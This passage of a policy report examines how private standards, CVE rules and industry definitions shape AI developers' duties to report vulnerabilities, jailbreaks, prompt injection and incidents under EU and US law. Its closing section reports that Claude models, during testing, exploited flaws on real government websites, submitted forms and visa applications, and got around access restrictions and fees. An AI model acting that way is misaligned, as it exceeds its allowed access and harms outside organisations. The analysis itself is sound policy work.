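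ENISA also runs the European vulnerability database, which opened to the public in May 2025. It lists publicly known flaws, their severity, the affected products, and any patches or advice. Suppliers can register flaws there voluntarily. Because the entries are public, the database helps users after disclosure, but a developer can't use it to confidentially report a flaw that has no fix.

Neither law provides for a service like Gold Eagle's, which takes in reports in bulk and removes duplicates. A developer whose model found 500 flaws in European software could send them to a coordinator, but the coordinator would have to sort them with whatever staff its government provides. The developer could also report the flaws directly to the suppliers. In July, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published advice for software companies on receiving such reports and working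 with the people who send them, according to Inside Privacy. The advice is not binding, but from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide a contact address for vulnerability reports.

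## How can a private standard acquire legal force?

The AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models but does not define it. A committee of engineers may end up defining it in a technical standard, a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as encrypting files or testing a product. Companies are normally free to ignore a standard. It acquires legal force only when a law, a regulator or a contract attaches consequences to it.

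### From request to presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated broad requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. Three private organizations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write these at the Commission's request. The European Commission describes the process in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request that identifies the legal requirements the standard should cover.
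2. Experts who have joined through their national standards bodies draft the text. Commission officials attend meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the law.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The burden of proof shifts to the regulator, which can still try to show that the company broke the law. Article 40 of the AI Act sets out this rule for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 55(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, repeats it for the most capable models.

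A company may comply without following the standard. In practice, however, following it can be the only way to demonstrate compliance, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, observes in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Under Article 27 of the Cyber Resilience Act, those are the essential cybersecurity requirements in Annex I, such as selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The duty to report an exploited vulnerability within 24 hours is in Article 14, so following a standard would not create a presumption that a company had reported on time. Under the AI Act, the presumption in Article 55(2) covers every duty in Article 55(1), including incident reporting, so a future standard could specify how many days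 "without undue delay" allows.

### What applies while there is no standard

So far, the Commission has requested AI standards only for high-risk systems. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that it is delaying standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first. The AI Act provides two substitutes for standards, the Code and common specifications that the Commission writes itself.

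| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | The Commission | The Commission, which published a text by independent experts |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity, once cited | Presumption of conformity | Helps to show compliance, with no presumption |
| What a company that does something else must show | That its own means of compliance are adequate | That its own solution is at least equivalent | That its own means of compliance are adequate |

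Common specifications are a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and either no standards body accepted the request or the standard is late, does not comply with the request, or insufficiently addresses fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard and none expected within a reasonable period. To write a common specification for Article 55, the Commission would therefore have to request a standard and wait for that process to fail. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 27 - 34)* shows that the Cyber Resilience Act also requires a request first.

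Developers may rely on the Code "until a harmonised standard is published". "Published" could mean publication by the standards body or citation by the Commission, which may come months later. Citation is the more sensible reading, because otherwise developers could lose the right to rely on the Code before the standard gave them a presumption of conformity.

Standards take an average of six years to develop. On October 6, 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that it expects to cut this to four. The proposal would let the Commission send some requests for standards to bodies other than the three it uses now, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* adds that companies could use interim outputs to support claims of conformity. Access to interim outputs might help frontier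 developers more than the shorter average, since even four years is a long time in AI. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

### How one clause could settle an AI Office decision

Suppose the Commission requests a security standard for frontier models and cites it in January 2030, and that clause 8.2 of the standard requires two employees to approve any transfer of model weights out of storage. The clause lets them log in with passwords and does not require physical security keys. In June, an intruder uses two employees' stolen passwords to approve a transfer and copies a developer's weights. The AI Office investigates whether the developer's cybersecurity was adequate.

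The developer produces records showing that it followed clause 8.2. The Office must then presume that the developer's control over transfers was adequate. It can rebut this by showing that the records are false, or that the intruder took the weights from a backup server that the standard does not cover. It could also argue that physical keys would have stopped the theft at little cost. But the developer would answer that the Commission accepted passwords when it cited the standard, and a fine would be hard to defend. So the drafters' choice not to require keys would probably decide the case.

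A second developer that required only one employee's approval would not break the law merely by departing from the clause. But it would have to show that its protection was adequate. The Office would naturally ask why one approval was as good as two, and so would use the clause as a benchmark even for a company that had rejected it.

The Office might conclude from the theft that clause 8.2 is too weak. A member state or the European Parliament could then object formally to the standard, and the Commission could keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would presumably affect only later conduct, so the first developer could still rely on the presumption for the June theft.

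### Open wording and industry practice

A private text can influence a decision without being requested or cited. To apply Article 55's phrase "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", the AI Office has to look at how competent developers and testers evaluate models. A benchmark written by academics, or a testing protocol agreed by a group of companies, could within months of publication become evidence of what the law requires.

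Tying legal obligations to the state of the art makes the law more adaptable, but it also gives the leading developers influence over their own obligations. If all of them skip an expensive test, each can argue that the test is not part of the state of the art.

An American court rejected a similar argument in 1932 in a case about the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. The tug had no working radio, so its crew missed a storm warning and a barge sank. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. The AI Office could likewise treat the best available method as the state of the art, even if few developers use it. Without a presumption of conformity, developers can't be sure which method the office will choose.

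### How private standards enter U.S. law

U.S. federal law has no general equivalent of the presumption of conformity. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, but it does not require companies to follow those standards. The Office of Management and Budget says in Circular A-119 that such a body must be open, balance different interests, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus. A body that admitted only frontier developers would probably not qualify.

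A standard becomes binding on companies if an agency incorporates it by reference, which means that a regulation requires compliance with the named standard without reprinting it. The agency normally has to invite public comment on the regulation first. The reference covers only the edition it names, so if the standards body publishes a stricter edition, companies can keep following the old one until the agency amends its regulation. No federal rule currently requires frontier developers to test their models or report flaws, so agencies have no obvious regulation in which to incorporate a standard for them.

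States have used several other methods. Nevada requires businesses that accept payment cards to follow the current version of a security standard written by the card industry, so the industry can change what the law requires by updating the standard. Texas's AI law gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with federal guidance on generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognized framework, which could be a private one.

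California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their published safety frameworks. The state could enforce a developer's promise to follow a particular standard, even though the law does not name one that developers must adopt.

A contract can make a standard binding without government involvement. For example, a bank might require its AI supplier to follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and to report any breach within 48 hours. If the supplier did neither, the bank could sue for damages or end the contract, even if no law required either measure.

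### Two court cases on harmonised standards

The leading EU judgment on the status of harmonised standards is *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), case C-613/14, from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). James Elliott Construction had built a youth center in Dublin on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained pyrite and did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly in its sulphur content. On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it could interpret a standard written by a private body.

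The CJEU held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". It relied on the fact that the standard's text determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity, and on the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring the standard's development. The standard had this status even though companies could prove compliance in other ways.

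The judgment also limited a standard's legal effect. The standard did not bind the Irish court on how to establish a breach of contract, and the presumption did not settle whether the rock was of good enough quality under Irish sales law. An AI developer that followed a cited standard might satisfy the AI Office and still lose a customer's lawsuit over the same security breach.

*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that the judgment concerns only the court's power to answer questions from national courts. This reading became harder to defend on March 5, 2024, when the CJEU decided *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), a case that did not come from a national court. Two nonprofit groups had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial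 interests. The CJEU ruled that the standards were part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The scope of this second ruling is disputed. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) argues that the ruling obliges the EU to publish standards without waiting for a request and calls their copyright protection into question. The Commission's October proposal would provide free access through dedicated repositories. In the United States, a federal appeals court reached a partly similar result in 2023. It held that Public.Resource.Org, one of the two groups in the EU case, could post standards that regulations had incorporated by reference, because its noncommercial copying was fair use.

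Neither ruling gives the public access to the drafting process. The European Commission maintains that draft standards and meeting minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect before citation. On this view, the public gains a right to read a standard only after citation, when the important choices have already been made.

### Should private bodies make these choices?

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how private bodies were drafting standards for the AI Act. It objected that the drafters' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings were secret, and that large technology companies dominated the work. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September, she noted that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

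Security standards involve choices of this sort. A standard for protecting model weights has to specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop. Leaving out hackers who work for governments would save developers a great deal of money, but the public would bear more of the risk. An engineer can estimate the cost of stopping them, but whether the protection is worth the money is a political question. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, argues that standards should follow political decisions.

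The Commission defended the system in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and that EU money helps consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it has no official figures of its own.

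The Commission's best argument is that it can refuse to cite a standard, and it has shown some willingness to reject unsuitable texts. In February 2025 it reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with their scope and level of detail. It also concluded that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the Act's quality management standard, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act rest on different ideas of risk. That objection concerned the purpose of the law, not just technical errors.

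But the Commission has limited room to refuse a standard. It says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the required procedure and satisfies the law. In the imaginary case of clause 8.2, it might prefer physical keys but have no legal ground to insist on them. Refusing a standard that is already late also leaves companies without guidance they were waiting for, which puts pressure on the Commission to accept an imperfect text.

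Whether a private standard can have legal force under U.S. constitutional law also depends on who has the final say. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working conditions for the rest of the industry. In 2025, it upheld a telecommunications subsidy program that a private company helps run, because the Federal Communications Commission still makes the decisions. Under these cases, an agency is in a fairly strong position if it chooses a particular edition of a standard and puts it through public comment. A law that automatically adopts an industry group's future editions is easier to challenge.

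The Ombudsman closed the EU inquiry on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply. That conclusion concerns the Commission's conduct and leaves open whether lawmakers should give private bodies this much influence.

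## Which legal definitions are private bodies helping to write?

No harmonised standard yet covers the duties of frontier developers. Companies and regulators still have to decide what the words in the laws mean, and they could borrow definitions that several private bodies have published. The terms that matter most for vulnerability reporting are frontier model, vulnerability, adversarial testing and incident. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose documents often appear alongside those of private bodies, is a U.S. government agency.

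### Frontier model

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of their most capable models. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

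The laws mostly use training compute instead, which can give different results. The table applies five tests to an imaginary model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and is better than any rival at finding software vulnerabilities.

| Test | What decides | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes, unless the developer persuades the Commission that it poses no systemic risk |
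| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's classified test of hacking ability | Probably, but the threshold is secret |
| Frontier Model Forum | Performance against models at least a year old | Yes |

A compute threshold lets a developer work out its duties before training starts. The NSA's test is closer to what officials worry about, but a developer can't check its own model against a secret score.

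The Forum's earlier definition was narrower and, according to Longterm Wiki, covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Forum says it now prefers a broader definition so that more organizations can contribute to its work. As a membership rule, the broader definition lets more companies join, but the same words in a statute would impose duties on more companies, including some whose models are most of a year behind the leading ones.

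The Forum's definition also updates automatically. A model stops qualifying once a better one has been widely deployed for 12 months, so a legislature would never have to revise a numerical threshold. But a developer would have to track its rivals' release dates and test results to know whether it still had duties, and someone would have to define "widely deployed".

### What Anthropic's figures mean for compute thresholds

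On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. This gave lawmakers a reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold. There was an earlier hint in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI. Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

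California's threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure also includes training after the first stage, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. These models are therefore probably below the threshold as California counts it.

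The EU counts more computation toward a model's total than California does. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention. If a company has a very large unreleased model write training text for a smaller one, the EU adds the computation used to write that text to the smaller model's total.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations is enough. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded it, though this is an outsider's guess. But California requires developers to report only incidents involving frontier models. If someone died because a thief took the weights of a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would probably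 not have to report it, even if it is a frontier developer.

In the EU, the same model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, would have five days to report the theft. A model trained with "considerably less" than 10^26 operations could still fall below that threshold, in which case the Commission would have to designate it before Article 55 applied.

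McCandlish concludes that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone misses capable models. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most rivals and so has more models between the two thresholds, McCandlish expects the change to affect it more than them, which makes the proposal hard to dismiss as self-serving.

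McCandlish's Hugging Face example is weaker. He reportedly argues that the episode fell outside regulation because the rules rely on a compute threshold. But California's stated reason was that the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, which a lower compute threshold would not have changed.

Frontier developers are also discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this loss. Each company would stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One difficulty for a legislature would be that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning,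 the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack.

### Vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to leave doubt about jailbreaks and prompt injections. Private texts point in different directions.

The international standards ISO/IEC 29147, on disclosing vulnerabilities, and ISO/IEC 30111, on handling them, describe a vulnerability as behavior that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. A company largely writes its own security policy. If a developer promises that its model will not help with cyberattacks, a researcher could argue that a jailbreak breaks that promise and is therefore a vulnerability. On this reading, a developer that promised less would have fewer vulnerabilities.

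The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems. It lists both jailbreaks and prompt injection as attack techniques but does not specify whether a product susceptible to them has a vulnerability. OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. That classification would be bad for developers if regulators adopted it, because it groups jailbreaking with indirect prompt injection, which fits the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a vulnerability much better.

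The European standards body ETSI has gone further and written security requirements specifically for AI. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, covers systems built on deep neural networks, including generative AI. The risks it addresses include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to the organization's announcement (ETSI (2026)). Although it is a European Standard, the Estonian standards catalog, in EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. A developer could still present its compliance with the standard to the AI Office as evidence of adequate security.

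CEN and CENELEC are writing the draft standards intended for the two EU acts. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is responsible for prEN 18282, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems. It is meant for Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. Another draft, prEN 40000-1-3, covers vulnerability handling under the Cyber Resilience Act and would matter to frontier developers mainly for the apps and coding agents that users install.

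| Document | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | A general definition and procedures for disclosure and repair | Published in 2018 and 2019; voluntary |
| CVE rules, version 4.2.0 | Tests for whether a flaw gets a number | In force since August 25, 2026, for organizations that assign numbers |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalog of attack techniques | Regularly updated; voluntary |
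| OWASP's list for language models | Ten categories of risk | 2025 edition; voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI | Published in December 2025; voluntary |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Draft |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | Vulnerability handling for connected products | Draft |

### Who decides whether a model flaw gets a number

The CVE Program is the only one of these bodies that rules on individual flaws. Its current rules contain no special test for AI models, so its decisions depend on general provisions and on who applies them.

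Suppose a researcher publishes a jailbreak for ChatGPT and asks for a CVE number. OpenAI assigns the numbers for its own products, and it would refuse because its numbering policy (OpenAI (2025)) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Because the jailbreak is already public, the CVE Program's rules then require a "root", an organization that supervises several number-assigners, to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If so, the root must have another organization assign the number within 72 hours of the root learning of the refusal. If the jailbreak were still private and OpenAI decided that it was not a vulnerability, the researcher would have to use a dispute procedure.

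The root would probably look at the rule on bypassed detectors, which favors OpenAI because safety filters are imperfect. But if the root could not clearly decide, under the rules it should assign a number anyway.

OpenAI also generally does not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. The rules forbid refusing a number solely because a product is a cloud service, and they provide a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. A better defense of OpenAI's practice is that users usually don't have to do anything when a company repairs its own server. The rules recommend publishing and numbering a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act.

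NVIDIA offers a stricter test for flaws in models. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the flaw must be specific enough to that model that giving it a number would help users fix it. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. If an attacker tricks a website into revealing its database, the fault is in the website, because it passed on the attacker's query.

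Practice already follows this reasoning in part. In February 2025, the number CVE-2024-3303 was assigned to the software company GitLab's product, not to the model, for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of private issues (entries in a project's task list). CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists the flaw with the affected versions and a weakness category for prompts that a language model cannot tell apart from its developer's instructions.

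Company policies show a similar split. Piao and colleagues found that vendors' disclosure policies treated prompt injection as in scope 71 percent of the time and model extraction 90 percent of the time, but jailbreaking only 27 percent. A regulator that looked to industry practice would find support for counting prompt injection and model extraction as vulnerabilities, but much less for counting jailbreaking.

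The CVE rules could also help with a question that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves open, which is how many vulnerabilities a widespread weakness counts as. When many products are at risk because they rely on the same feature of another product, the rules assign a single CVE number if no one can use that feature safely. Otherwise, each product that fails to use it safely gets its own number. Prompt injection would therefore get one number if no agent could read web pages safely, but many if asking for the user's approval were enough to make an agent safe. ENISA has not adopted this method. A developer that used it to treat prompt injection as one vulnerability might file far fewer reports, but it would have to concede that its product had a flaw nobody knew how to fix.

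Keeping jailbreaks out of the definition spares developers from 24-hour deadlines and from public entries that customers and journalists can count. But *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, argues that without shared identifiers, researchers describe the same AI flaw differently, which makes it slower to detect and fix. Zafran sells vulnerability management products, so it has an interest in a longer list, but its point about duplicate descriptions is sound. For example, a bank that uses three models has no common list for checking whether a new jailbreak affects all of them.

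### Adversarial testing

The AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not define it. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum published a similar description that month, calling red-teaming a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

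The order's definition starts from flaws, while the Frontier Model Forum's starts from capabilities, a small difference that matters for reporting. A later technical report by the Forum develops the focus on capabilities. It describes "frontier capability assessments", which measure whether a model could contribute to serious harm. In one example, testers ask novices to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

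A capability assessment can show that a model is dangerous without finding any flaws in it. Testers might switch off the model's safeguards to see what it can do. A red team instead leaves the safeguards on and looks for a way through them. A developer could therefore have an excellent capability assessment but have found no jailbreaks because it never looked for them.

If the AI Office accepted capability assessments as adversarial testing, developers would have fewer flaws to document under Article 55. They would also have less evidence to offer if someone later found a jailbreak and the Office asked whether their safeguards had ever been tested against a serious attack. Signatories of the Code have little room for this reading because the Code calls for red-teaming and for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, but companies that haven't signed it have more.

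The Forum also notes in its report that some developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. So a company may choose both its capability tests and the results that count as bad. ATLAS, a non-profit's catalog of attack techniques, could provide a more independent standard for red-teaming. If regulators came to expect developers to try every relevant technique in it, the catalog would become a practical minimum for testing, though it would cover only attacks that somebody had already described.

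### Incident

The AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. ISO/IEC 27035, an international standard on managing security incidents, has a wider test, which includes events that *can* harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations. If an intruder reached a server holding model weights but left without opening them, that might count as an incident under the standard, but almost certainly not as a serious incident under the AI Act.

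A developer that adopted the ISO definition internally would record many more events than it had to report. These records would help it notice patterns and show a regulator that it had tracked incidents properly, but a court could order the company to hand them over. The narrower definition produces fewer records and, as the Hugging Face attack showed, more arguments about whether anything reportable happened.

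In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a wider agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, threats, and capabilities of concern. A member could therefore tell its rivals about a jailbreak that no one has used, even though no EU or U.S. law requires it to tell a government. The agreement also addresses jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

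The information members exchange stays within the group. The Forum publishes technical reports and issue briefs, but outsiders can't see how many flaws members have shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether anyone fixed them. Developers outside the Forum, including the makers of many open-weight models, don't receive the warnings. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and must publicly acknowledge their risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*.

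Keeping working jailbreaks confidential makes sense because a list of them would help attackers. It is less clear why the number of flaws shared each year has to be secret.

In January 2025, the U.S. agency CISA offered a voluntary alternative, a playbook on how companies can report and share details of security threats to AI. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes it as a joint effort with leading U.S. technology companies. MITRE runs another exchange through ATLAS, in which participants submit incidents and receive anonymized reports of other incidents.

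### Who sits on the committees

The CVE Board approves every change to the rules that decide which vulnerabilities get a CVE number. Its minutes from October 1, 2025 list 23 members, 13 of whom attended (CVE Board, 2025).

| Affiliation in the minutes | Members | Attended |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and security companies (such as Microsoft, Cisco and CrowdStrike) | 8 | 7 |
| Security consultancies and testing firms | 3 | 1 |
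| MITRE and a community research group | 2 | 1 |
| U.S. government (CISA and NIST) | 3 | 0 |
| None given | 7 | 4 |

Microsoft is the only frontier developer represented on the Board. One member works at Microsoft and another at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had no listed representative. The companies with the most seats make ordinary software and security products, and their interests sometimes differ from those of model developers.

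At this meeting, the program's AI Working Group presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get numbers. The group had concluded that most problems arise in applications, not in models. None of the three government members attended the discussion. Their absence from one meeting is weak evidence that they lack influence, especially since CISA also funds the program.

The program does consult more widely. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July 2026 forum on AI-enabled discovery, according to the CVE Program's notes (2026). Its panels included people from NVIDIA, Broadcom, Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, Capital One and CISA. Participants supported further work on the program's data and processes but reached no clear consensus on broader changes.

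The share of company experts on JTC 21 is disputed. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 of the committee's experts and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent for civil society groups. In the survey that the Commission cited to the European Ombudsman, company experts were a minority. The two counts cover different people and may classify consultants differently. The dispute can't be settled until the standards bodies publish the experts' affiliations.

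The Frontier Model Forum's members are frontier AI developers, so any definition it writes is an industry definition, even if the work behind it is careful.

### Has industry pressure changed any wording?

In the best-documented case, a private body borrowed from governments. ETSI's AI standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Companies could comment during the process, but public officials supplied much of the starting text.

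There is evidence that lobbying influenced the AI Act itself. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had proposed several amendments that later appeared in the version Parliament approved. OpenAI argued in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and the final law takes the same position. Other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI's request mattered.

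The 2024 edition of the CVE rules suggested that bypassing a detector could be a vulnerability if the product explicitly claimed to detect that pattern. The August 2026 edition replaces that example with exceptions for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective" and for specific faults in how a company built them. The new wording probably helps developers that advertise their safety filters, although the rules still mention violations of a security "policy or claim" as a factor. Several companies on the Board sell products that detect attacks and would benefit in the same way. This gives them a motive, but no published evidence shows that they asked for the change.

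Other cases show only possible influence. NVIDIA's argument that numbers belong to applications closely resembles the AI Working Group's conclusion, but experts could have reached the same view independently. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* describes the company's work with CVE Program participants on adapting the program to AI. Cisco has a more formal role because Robust Intelligence, which it acquired, sits on the leadership committee of the working group that classifies AI weaknesses for a related MITRE list (Cisco). The committee seat documents Cisco's participation, and the weakness category attached to GitLab's flaw comes from the same list, but neither fact shows that Cisco wrote the category or what it asked for.

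Frontier developers may soon have more say in how vulnerabilities are reported. In April 2026, a CISA official called for closer integration of AI companies into the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The program's pilot for frontier companies asks participants to join its Researcher Working Group, which develops standards for researchers who assign CVE numbers. SC Media reports that only Board members and certain active CVE number assigners may join the group, and that its discussions are marked to restrict sharing. A developer in the pilot could therefore help write the rules for reporting AI-found vulnerabilities, while most maintainers of the affected software could not attend the meetings.

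## Which flaws need not be reported, and should they be?

Private definitions can widen or narrow a reporting duty only where a law already imposes one. Most duties in force begin when someone is harmed or an attack occurs, so a developer can know about a serious flaw for months without having to tell anyone.

Suppose a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, sells its products in Europe, and earns enough to fall under all of California's SB 53. It faces five separate events in December 2026. The table shows whom the company would have to tell about each one, and how soon, under the rules written for AI developers and connected products. It leaves out duties that depend on other facts, such as whether a breach exposed personal data.

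| Event | AI Act and Code of Practice | Cyber Resilience Act | U.S. federal policy | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find a way around a model's safeguards, with no known harm | No incident report; possibly an updated Model Report to the AI Office, within 5 business days of confirming it | None | No binding duty | None |
| A thief copies unreleased weights | AI Office, 5 days | Probably none | White House task force expects immediate disclosure; CISA within 72 hours once the CIRCIA rule applies | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm |
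| Attackers exploit a flaw in the company's downloadable coding agent | AI Office, 5 days, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | CSIRT and ENISA: 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Task force expects immediate disclosure if a model is involved | None, unless it causes a critical safety incident |
| A model finds a critical flaw in an open-source library | None | None yet; from December 11, 2027, the library's maintainer, if the company's products contain the library | Voluntary report to Gold Eagle | None |
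| A model takes unintended actions on real websites during testing | AI Office, 5 days, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise probably none | None for the model's developer | Task force expects immediate disclosure to the government and those affected | None, unless it causes grave harm or involves deceiving the developer |

Only the attack on the coding agent has a clear, binding deadline that does not depend on a voluntary code. The five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights applies only because the company signed the Code.

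No rule requires the company to alert anyone to the safeguard bypass, unless the company decides that the bypass justifies an updated Model Report. No binding rule covers the library flaw today either, and none will after December 2027 if the company does not use the library in a product. The New York and Illinois laws would change little, because they define a reportable incident exactly as California's does, according to Arnold and Llerena.

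The unintended actions on websites are the hardest to classify, and Anthropic has supplied a real example.

### Anthropic's report of October 9

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken actions nobody asked for during testing, on real websites belonging to outside organizations, including federal, state and local agencies. The models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and got around restrictions on public data (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

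*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. It submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes another test, in which Claude Mythos 5 requested an access token from a state agency's website and so avoided a fee that visitors were supposed to pay for the data.

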